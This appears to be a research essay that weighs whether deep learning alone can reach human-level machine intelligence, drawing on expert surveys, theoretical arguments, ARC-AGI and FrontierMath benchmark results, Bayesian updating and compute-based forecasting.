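Many systems already combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes how AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, used a neural network to pick out promising moves and a symbolic search to explore where they led. In a project called Program-Aided Language, an LLM translates a question into Python code, a computer runs it, and the LLM puts the result into words. Python is symbolic too, so by this standard any LLM that can run code is a mixed system, and that includes most of the leading ones.

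Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study and works at IBM, which is pursuing this approach, suggested a more ambitious version in an interview with Brodsky in *Beyond big models*. In Rossi's version, an LLM could propose an answer and a symbolic component could check whether it makes logical sense. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Nature, where the Scientific American article first appeared, that simply combining the two is pointless. Colelough wants a "conductor" that decides when to use each, and says that a conductor that could do this in any field of knowledge would count as AGI. Nobody has built one, so a mixed system may need a new idea just as much as a purely neural one.

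Other researchers think combining neural networks with symbolic AI is the wrong direction. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, has argued since 2019 that methods based on large amounts of data and computing power repeatedly beat methods based on human insight. He told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has called the symbolic approach "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Someone can reject symbolic AI and still think that larger LLMs are not enough and that deep learning needs a new architecture.

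A mixed system could be the first HLMI even if deep learning alone would eventually have produced one. Jiayuan Mao, then a doctoral student at MIT, built a system in which a neural network recognizes objects and a symbolic program works out how they are related, for instance whether a rubber object is behind a green one. Mao estimates that a neural network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, whereas the mixed system needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the mixed system reaches 92%. If mixed systems also needed far fewer examples on harder tasks, a company might build the first HLMI that way because it was cheaper, and nobody would learn whether a purely neural system would have worked.

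The AAAI panel asked survey respondents how much symbolic AI human-level reasoning would require at a minimum. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, including 24.8% who said three-quarters or more, while 38.2% said a quarter or less. These fractions are hard to interpret. When an LLM writes a Python program to solve an arithmetic problem, the neural network does nearly all the computing, but Python does all the arithmetic. One respondent could call that system 1% symbolic and another half symbolic.

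### What the polls asked

In the same AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, according to The Decoder. Skeptics of deep learning cite this result more often than any other. The wording is closest to the larger-LLM reading, although "current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs. The question left out ordinary improvements and new architectures, so someone who expected a better kind of neural network to reach AGI by 2035 could have answered "very unlikely".

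The survey had 475 respondents, but AAAI let them choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. About a fifth of the full sample were students.

The answers are also at least a year and a half old, and the meaning of "current approaches" has changed since then. When AAAI published the report in March 2025, the panel described "large reasoning models", LLMs that work through a problem at length before answering, as research into making the models' reasoning more reliable. Developers now routinely train LLMs to reason this way. A respondent who thought in early 2025 that scaling needed this addition could think today that scaling is enough, without having changed their mind.

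Scientific American reports that the vast majority of AAAI members said neural networks alone can't reach human-level intelligence, and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) puts the figure at 84%. This doubt is stronger than doubt about scaling, because it also covers neural networks with new architectures. But someone who holds it can still expect a system that combines neural networks with other methods to succeed soon.

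Doubts about scaling were also common before ChatGPT. In the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, only 17% of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field. Respondents overestimated how many of their colleagues would agree, guessing 47% on average.

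The most confident result comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, where Barnett (2020) asked *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* By November 2025, 274 forecasters had answered, and the site's combined forecast was 95%. This can be consistent with the AAAI responses, despite the apparent conflict, because "based on" is loose. Most people would probably apply it to AlphaGo, even though AlphaGo relied on symbolic search. The imaginary person with credences of 10%, 40%, 80% and 95% could call scaling "very unlikely" to yield AGI in the AAAI survey and then enter 95% on Metaculus.

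There is also some disagreement among the forecasters behind the 95%. Slightly earlier, when 267 people had answered, the median on the page for Barnett's question was 95.0% but the mean was 84.8%. If every forecaster counts equally, the higher half of the answers must average between 95% and 100%, so the lower half must average between about 70% and 75%. Someone who prefers to average people's probabilities, as AI Impacts does with dates, would use about 85% instead of 95%.

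Both figures probably overstate forecasters' confidence that deep learning can produce AGI. Nobody can check what the first AGI is based on until it exists, and Metaculus plans to settle the question on January 1, 2100. Forecasters may therefore have considered only futures in which AGI arrives by then, which is more likely if deep learning can produce it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 if deep learning can produce it, and a 30% chance if researchers need some other method. Let *c* be the forecaster's credence that deep learning can produce it. Among the futures with an AGI before 2100, the share in which it is based on deep learning is

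0.95*c* / (0.95*c* + 0.30(1 − *c*)).

This share is 95% when *c* is about 86%, and 85% when *c* is about 64%. The two conditional chances are only illustrative, and the correction would be smaller for a forecaster who thought other methods were also likely to succeed this century. But using Metaculus's 95% as a credence in the sufficiency assumption would be a mistake, even before considering how loosely "based on" can be read.

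Both polls were about AGI, which by most definitions is easier to reach than HLMI. Anyone who thinks a method can't reach AGI should usually think it can't reach HLMI either, but a method could reach AGI and still fall short of HLMI. Confidence that deep learning can reach AGI is therefore an upper limit on confidence that it can reach HLMI.

### Expecting both a breakthrough and an early date

Of the three polls, the one Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9, 2026, comes closest to the sufficiency assumption, because Cybernews asked whether AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech reports that 52.4% of the 103 researchers said it does, 19.4% said current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% said they might be. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

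On the date, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66.0%. Some people must therefore have given both answers, and we can calculate the minimum number.

The percentages mean that 54 of the 103 researchers think a breakthrough is needed and 68 think AGI exists or will within five years. Only 35 did not give an early date, so at least 19 of the 54 who think a breakthrough is needed must have given one. That is at least 18.4% of all the researchers and 35% of those 54. The published totals are also consistent with all 54 having given an early date.

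It is less certain what these 19 people believe. Anywhere from none to all of them could be among the 23 who said that AGI exists. It would be odd for someone who said that to say also that AGI still needs a breakthrough, but some respondents may have been thinking of a breakthrough that has already happened, or may have answered carelessly. Any of the 19 who did not say that AGI exists must expect it within the next five years, and must expect somebody to make the breakthrough and build a working system in that time.

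If they do expect an early breakthrough, it may be because they expect AI to help find it. In the same poll, 26.2% said that AI systems can already speed up their own research and development, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. Cybernews has not shown that these are the same people.

Respondents to the poll must also decide for themselves how large an advance must be to count as a fundamental breakthrough. The imaginary person who gives 40% to improved LLMs and 80% to deep learning with a new architecture would probably say that a breakthrough is needed if they count a new architecture as one, and that current methods might be sufficient if they don't.

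In the Cybernews poll, 45.6% of respondents thought current methods were or might be sufficient, whereas only 24% of AAAI's respondents did not call scaling unlikely to succeed. This difference is not enough to conclude that opinion moved towards current methods between the two polls. Cybernews had 103 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the sample were random, and it was not. Cybernews ran the poll online among people who had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints. Of its respondents, 43.7% were in Europe, 26.2% in Asia and 21.4% in North America, whereas 53% of AAAI's were in North America.

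### Companies and universities

Company leaders tend to be much more confident than academics. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that systems that "start to point to AGI" are coming into view, and reports that many researchers regard such claims as marketing. The leaders know about unreleased systems and have a financial interest in the answer, as they do when they forecast dates.

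AAAI's survey mostly reflects academics' views. Of its respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Only 24% of respondents to the question on scaling did not think it unlikely to yield AGI. If the people who answered that question had the same mix of employers as the whole sample, at least 43 of every 67 academics, or 64%, thought it unlikely. The corporate researchers could all have held either view.

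In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) provide more direct evidence about how the two groups think. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, for 40 to 60 minutes each, about whether AI systems will take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere.

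The interviewees largely agreed about the first steps. Seventeen described AI systems that begin as coding assistants, gradually work more independently and finally make scientific discoveries. A scientist at a leading company thought a model very good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. The interviewees' predictions diverged after that point. Field and colleagues found the academics more skeptical than the company researchers about explosive growth.

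An academic could think that deep learning is enough for HLMI and still doubt that progress will explode, for example because experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is, so this disagreement is not quite about deep learning. The two groups' views also overlapped. One professor expected that humans would become the bottleneck in AI research and that companies would try to remove them from it.

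The sample was also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, and most of the others through papers and workshops on closely related subjects. The academics in the study may therefore take an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics in general. If so, the true divide would be wider than the one found in the interviews.

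The path most interviewees described also raises a possibility that none of the four readings covers. LLMs might never do every task better and more cheaply than people, but become good enough at AI research to invent a different kind of system that can. Someone who expects this could truthfully tell a pollster that scaling LLMs will not produce HLMI and that a fundamental breakthrough is needed, yet expect HLMI as early as the most confident believers in LLMs do.

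## Arguments that deep learning lacks something, and how they have fared

People who think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) needs a fundamentally new idea usually argue that deep learning lacks a particular ability, most often applying a rule to unfamiliar cases, learning from few examples, continuing to learn after training, or understanding the physical world. A group of cognitive scientists also claims to have proved that nobody can produce a human-like mind by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. These arguments rule out different approaches, so an argument against larger LLMs may not apply to improved LLMs, a new architecture or a mixed system.

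### Applying a rule to unfamiliar cases

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that human abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They explained this by proposing that the mind stores the parts of a thought separately and combines them by rules, as a symbolic program does. Nothing about a neural network guarantees that it will have both abilities, since training could produce a network that understands one sentence but not the other. They concluded that a network either fails to explain human thought or succeeds only by implementing a symbolic system.

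Someone can accept all of this and still think deep learning is enough. If training alone can produce a network that carries out a symbolic system, nobody needs to add the symbols by hand. Engineers also don't need a guarantee that an ability will appear, as long as it appears reliably. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in Nature that they had trained a small network on many invented mini-languages, each of which required it to work out new word meanings from a few examples. The network then combined unfamiliar words about as systematically as people did, although it failed at kinds of combination it had not practiced.

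Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, showed in the late 1990s how a network can miss a rule that seems obvious to people. He trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When given an odd number, the networks copied the other digits correctly but still put a 0 at the end. Each output digit had its own parameters, and those for the last digit had only been trained to produce a 0. A network that uses the same parameters at every position, as a transformer largely does, can apply what it has learned about the other digits to the last one. This failure therefore came from the design of the network, not from deep learning as such.

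Marcus's general premise is that neural networks do well within the range of their training examples and badly outside it. The usual reply is that an LLM's training data cover so much that few tasks fall outside that range. This reply is good for tasks like writing a contract, but weaker for HLMI, which requires machines to be able to do every task, including those nobody has written about.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmarks, argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers with enough practice data can train a system to do any one task well. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns skills it has not practiced.

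Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, like Marcus's, supports mixed systems and counts against all purely neural ones, whether larger LLMs, improved LLMs or new architectures. Chollet's argument counts mainly against larger LLMs, because more data and parameters could raise a system's skill without making it better at acquiring new skills.

### Learning from few examples

A child hears very roughly 10 million words a year, or 100 million by the age of ten. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion fragments of text, about 100,000 times as much as a child hears in those ten years. This difference implies that deep learning is not enough only if HLMI must do tasks for which few examples exist, such as repairing the first boiler of a new design, and if gradual improvements will not close the gap.

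The comparison between the child and the LLM is not quite fair. It leaves out everything the child sees and touches and whatever evolution built into the brain, and it compares a child learning one language with a model learning dozens, along with law, medicine and programming. It might be better to ask how many examples a trained LLM needs for a new task. Often a few in its context window are enough. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a January 2026 paper on retraining LLMs, starts from this ability.

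Developers can also spread the cost of inefficient learning across many copies of a system. If training an AI system for a job costs a thousand times as much as training a person, but a million copies do the job, the training costs a thousandth as much per worker. For a job that only a dozen people in the world do, the training would still cost far more per worker than training a person. Since HLMI has to do every task more cheaply than people, such rare jobs could delay it for a long time, even if a developer could in principle train a system for each one.

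The need for data is therefore a serious objection to larger LLMs but a weaker one to improved LLMs, because developers can generate practice tasks or find ways for the models to learn more from each example. Mixed systems may need even less data. Jiayuan Mao's object-recognition system, for example, needed only a tenth of the examples.

### Learning that lasts

An LLM with fixed parameters does not improve on the job as an employee does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks companies outside programming get little value from AI because the models lack abilities that most jobs require. He rejects the common explanation that new technology takes time to spread.

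Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* why a longer context window might not help. Suppose a network learns to imitate a game-playing program by watching it learn the video game Breakout, from random moves to expert play, over a million rounds of training. The network's developers then freeze its parameters. To keep imitating the program, the network would have to reproduce, with fixed parameters, improvements that the program made by changing its own parameters a million times. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to get the result of such a long learning process is to run it.

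In the discussion under the post, Byrnes applies this to LLMs with another thought experiment. A developer trains an LLM on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the LLM could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each can build only on the layers before it, which limits how many new concepts it can stack on top of each other in one pass. A human student does not have this limit, because studying changes the student's brain, and after a few weeks sentences that were once meaningless make sense.

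The best reply is that an LLM reads what it has already written before producing each new fragment of text, so a conclusion from the last layer can reach the first layer on the next pass. One reader suggested that an LLM could write itself an explanation of matrices that its early layers can absorb quickly, and that developers could use rewards to train it to do this well. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the LLM has to understand its own notes from scratch on every pass, like any other text. The reader still thought an LLM could learn this way, but conceded that current models are bad at it and that training by reward would be an inefficient way to improve them.

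Both sides are guessing, since nobody has run the experiment of training a large model from scratch on data with a whole branch of mathematics removed. That would also mean removing most of modern physics and machine learning.

The other reply is that the parameters don't have to stay fixed. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* describes one method of changing them. A model attempts a task without help, and a copy that has also seen an expert's demonstration calculates how likely each part of the attempt is. Training then adjusts the first model to match the copy, so that it no longer needs the demonstration. A reader of Byrnes's post mentioned another method, from the company Sakana, in which a second network reads a document and directly produces a small set of changes to the LLM's parameters.

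Byrnes agrees that a program that keeps collecting data and retraining the model would be learning, although not by imitation, and does not try to settle in the post whether such a system could work. In the discussion, however, Byrnes doubts that a closed group of LLMs could invent useful concepts and train them into their own parameters. Ruling out improved LLMs would require this extra claim, because the argument about fixed parameters counts only against larger LLMs. Byrnes explicitly tells readers not to conclude from that argument that LLMs cannot scale to superintelligence.

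*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post by a programmer who works with LLMs, reports that one of the weaker methods already works, though not yet very well. The programmer keeps a short file of notes that every new session reads, along with detailed documentation that the model can search. Such methods may be enough for some important jobs. One of Byrnes's critics argued that automating AI research would not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because mathematics, statistics and machine learning already supply most of the concepts. If so, LLMs that never learn as people do could still help design a successor that does.

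### The physical world

Yann LeCun argues that a system needs to predict the consequences of its actions, and that text contains too little information about the physical world to learn this from. LeCun's favorite calculation concerns a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

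That is about as much as the text used to train a large LLM, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read.

However, bytes are a poor measure of how much a child learns. One moment of vision looks much like the next, so most of these bytes repeat earlier ones, and people born blind grow up just as intelligent without them. Developers can train networks on images and video as well as text, and many already do.

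LeCun also argues against systems that produce their output one fragment at a time. If each fragment has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of *n* fragments has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of being correct. With an error rate of 1% and 500 fragments, this is 0.7%. The formula is right if mistakes are never corrected, but current models can notice and correct theirs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its GPT-5.6 Sol model finished the game Pokémon FireRed. The game takes thousands of actions, so the model could hardly have finished it if errors simply accumulated.

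LeCun's objection applies to LLMs, including larger or improved ones, but not to deep learning in general. He proposes a neural network that learns from video by predicting a summary of what happens next instead of every pixel, which would be a new architecture. His objection matters more for HLMI than for most definitions of AGI, because HLMI includes physical work.

### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

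Each argument so far concerns one ability, which a clever enough engineer might supply. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved something much stronger, that building human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable. This means that the time needed grows so fast with the complexity of the situations the system must handle that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough. If they are right, all four readings of "deep learning is enough" are false, including the one that allows mixed systems, because their proof lets the engineer use any method.

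They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution *D* of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* bits, with something a person might do in it, and the data contain no errors. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a slightly human-like way. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviors and *B*ₛ the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, the program must satisfy

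Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be tiny, provided it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If people might do two of ten possible things, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and 21% could be good enough. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

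Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this is intractable by connecting it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string with a single bit. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts the bit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast solution would give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that researchers believe have none.

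If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance by giving the method the examples and testing the program it produces on new ones. The program should beat chance if a perfect predictor exists, and cannot if none does. Repeating the test makes the answer reliable. But if researchers are right about NP-hard problems, Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

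Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that van Rooij and colleagues use *D* in two different senses. When they describe the engineer's task, *D* is the distribution of human behavior, but in their proof it is any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. They have therefore proved that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already accepted. It does not follow that no fast method can learn human behavior, which has far more structure than an arbitrary distribution. For example, a record of human chess games contains almost no illegal moves.

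If the proof worked for human behavior, it would also work for much easier tasks. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "human-like intelligence" with "recognizing the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. Neural networks learned to recognize these images in 2012. One could even substitute the task of telling dark images from light ones.

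Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behavior that really is unlearnable. For example, people can follow complicated procedures, some of which, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography, produce results that no learner could predict from examples alone. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such procedures, and that learning becomes easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. The data may also include a program for the procedure. Deliberately hiding the steps can make learning impossible, but that is weak evidence about ordinary human abilities.

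Children are another difficulty for the claim, because they learn to behave like people after observing others for a few years. Presumably they can do this because evolution has given them a brain suited to learning human behavior rather than arbitrary distributions. Researchers call such a built-in advantage an inductive bias, and a network gets one from its architecture. Nobody knows whether the right bias for HLMI will be found, and a theorem about arbitrary distributions cannot settle that question. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behavior is learnable.

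The theorem also concerns a different task from building HLMI. Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce what people do, whereas HLMI has to do the work better than people. A chess program can beat every human without playing like one. The theorem's standard is also so low that LLMs appear to meet it already, since they predict what people write next far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to observations of this kind that rigorous tests reveal large differences between AI systems and people. That may be true, but a system can differ greatly from people and still beat chance. The proof gives almost no reason to be less confident in deep learning.

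### What happened to ARC-AGI

If one of the other arguments is right, there should be tests that people pass and deep-learning systems keep failing. Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 as a test of this kind. In each puzzle, the player sees a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a hidden rule changes them, and must apply the rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing answers helps little. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, released a harder set of grids, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and replaced the grids with games in ARC-AGI-3 a year later.

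| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best at launch | Single digits |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
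| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

These figures, which are ARC Prize's own, partly support Chollet. Larger LLMs did lack something, but a fairly ordinary improvement supplied most of it. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, developers made their models and training data enormously larger, but the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose by only five percentage points. It then rose by 70 points with o3, which OpenAI had trained with rewards to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, and it scored 87.5% when allowed far more computing power.

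ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what the skeptics had in mind. A player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything lowers it. In ARC Prize's tests, people could solve all the games. OpenAI nevertheless estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games, because many people needed more actions than the baseline. A score of 62.7% is above that estimated average.

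ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. A harness is the program that gives a model the state of the game and sends its moves back to the test. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, but the amount Astra could remember differed.

OpenAI had investigated the problem in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The model reasons privately before each move, and OpenAI found that the official harness deleted this reasoning after the move. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping the oldest part, Sol's score on the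 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

The two harnesses used for Astra differ in the same way. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points more than Astra scored with the standard harness at maximum effort. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's earlier coverage did, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

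Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. For comparing machines with people, the adapted harness seems fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking between moves. "Unaided" in the definition of HLMI means without human help, and a program that stores a model's reasoning is part of the machine. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the vendor Strands Agents claims to have reached that score using Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. The official score is 30.2%. If the claim is true, Astra was not the first model able to play these games well, and much of the apparent progress between July and September came from the harness.

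With the adapted harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This makes it hard to maintain that deep-learning systems always need more experience than people do. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and acknowledges that it has not. Astra also invented compact notations for the games, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have recognized these notations as symbolic, but Astra produced them without anyone adding a symbolic component.

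The games are weaker evidence about Byrnes's argument. They require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and a player can learn the rules of one within a single session, without having to build twenty new concepts on top of one another as a student of linear algebra does. The difference between the harnesses even supports Byrnes's premise that a model with fixed parameters depends heavily on what it can reread. The games don't refute LeCun's argument either, because working out a grid game with exact, unchanging rules is much easier than predicting what happens when someone loosens a corroded valve.

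Cost is another reason why a score of 99.9% does not amount to HLMI, even for games. The run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,000 completed games, far more than the benchmark contains. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the real world is more complex and open-ended than its games.

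### FrontierMath Tier 4

ARC-AGI tests quick learning with little prior knowledge. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, is nearly the opposite, a set of research-level problems that can take specialist mathematicians weeks. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the best system solved about 5% of the problems when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. According to the article, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared that the tier could no longer distinguish between systems.

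The two percentages come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Errors in the questions may have caused some of the early failures, but they cannot explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

Tier 4 problems have definite answers that a computer can check, and developers are good at using rewards to train models on such tasks. The result is strong evidence against the view that LLMs can only repeat familiar solutions. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because the disagreement with him is about inventing new concepts and building on them, and a mathematician can solve a very hard problem with existing concepts.

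### How much a fallen benchmark should change a credence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *c* be a person's credence in the sufficiency assumption before the result, *p* the chance they would have given the result if the assumption is true, and *q* the chance if it is false. Their credence afterwards should be

*cp* / (*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*).

Suppose an AI system reaches human level on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the benchmark's release. Several people started with a 40% credence that deep learning is enough, and they agree that this result had a 60% chance if it is. They disagree only about the chance of the result if deep learning is not enough. The numbers are illustrative.

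| What the person thought of ARC-AGI-3 | Chance of the result if deep learning is not enough | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It measures the missing ability | 5% | 89% |
| It has a 20% chance of measuring it | 41% | 49% |
| It is a narrow test that will fall anyway | 50% | 44% |

Someone who believed that ARC-AGI-3 measured what deep learning lacks should now be fairly confident in deep learning. The result should barely change the view of someone who always regarded it as a narrow test, because they expected the games to be beaten whether or not deep learning is enough. The 41% in the middle row is the average of the other two chances, weighted by how likely the person thought the benchmark was to measure the missing ability (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50%).

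For the person in the middle row, the chance that ARC-AGI-3 measured the missing ability, if deep learning is not enough, has also fallen from 20% to about 2% (0.2 × 5% / 41%). This person can therefore reasonably remain a skeptic and look for a different test, even though that may look like moving the goalposts.

Skeptics would be moving the goalposts if they changed *q* after seeing the result. One way to check is to ask what they would have concluded if AI systems had kept failing the benchmark. With *q* at 5%, a failure would have lowered their credence from 40% to 22%, and with *q* at 50%, only to 35%. A skeptic who would have treated continued failure as strong evidence against deep learning can't now dismiss success as irrelevant. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove AGI, which suggests a high *q*. But it also expected AI systems to go on needing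 more actions than people, which suggests a lower *q* for the result on efficiency.

Success on several benchmarks is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent. For the person in the bottom row, each result like this one multiplies the odds by 60/50, or 1.2. Four independent results would therefore raise their credence from 40% to 58%. Results on the three versions of ARC-AGI and FrontierMath Tier 4 should raise it by less, because the same advance in training by reward probably contributed to most of them. Also, once AI systems had beaten ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a skeptic had good reason to expect that they would beat later tests too.

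A result would count for much more if skeptics had firmly predicted that it would not happen. Success in Byrnes's linear algebra experiment is a good candidate. Someone with 40% credence that deep learning is enough might give the LLM a 40% chance of success if it is enough and a 5% chance if it is not. A success would then raise their credence to 84%, and a failure would lower it to 30%.

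## Dates if deep learning is enough: estimates from computing power

Even if deep learning is enough for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), training the system may take more computing power than anyone can yet buy. A forecaster can estimate how much computing power the training needs, project how much developers will be able to afford, and find the first year in which they can afford enough. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known calculation of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety.

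Cotra's date is for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It would raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to 20% or 30%. TAI could come before HLMI, because people could make up for whatever the system did badly. It could also come later, because an economy needs time to put machines to work, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. Cotra's calculation leaves out this delay, since it gives the year somebody could afford to train the system.

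### From a brain to a training run

Cotra starts by estimating the brain's computing power. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Her central estimate is the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second. She assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain.

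The next step is the number of parameters. Networks of a given type do a fairly constant amount of arithmetic per parameter, and from this ratio Cotra gets about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training compute is then

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*ᵅ,

where *F* is the number of operations per second of the model's experience, *H* is the number of seconds of experience in one training example, and *KP*ᵅ is the number of examples that a model with *P* parameters needs. Cotra took *K* and *α* from experiments with existing networks. With *α* at about 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. A tenfold higher estimate for the brain therefore raises the training requirement about sixtyfold, since it increases both *F* and *P*.

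Cotra calls *H* the effective horizon, and it was her largest source of uncertainty. It measures how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. If *H* is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the median requirement is about

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

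The last factor on the left, which follows from Cotra's published median, is about one example for every three parameters.

### Six anchors and their dates

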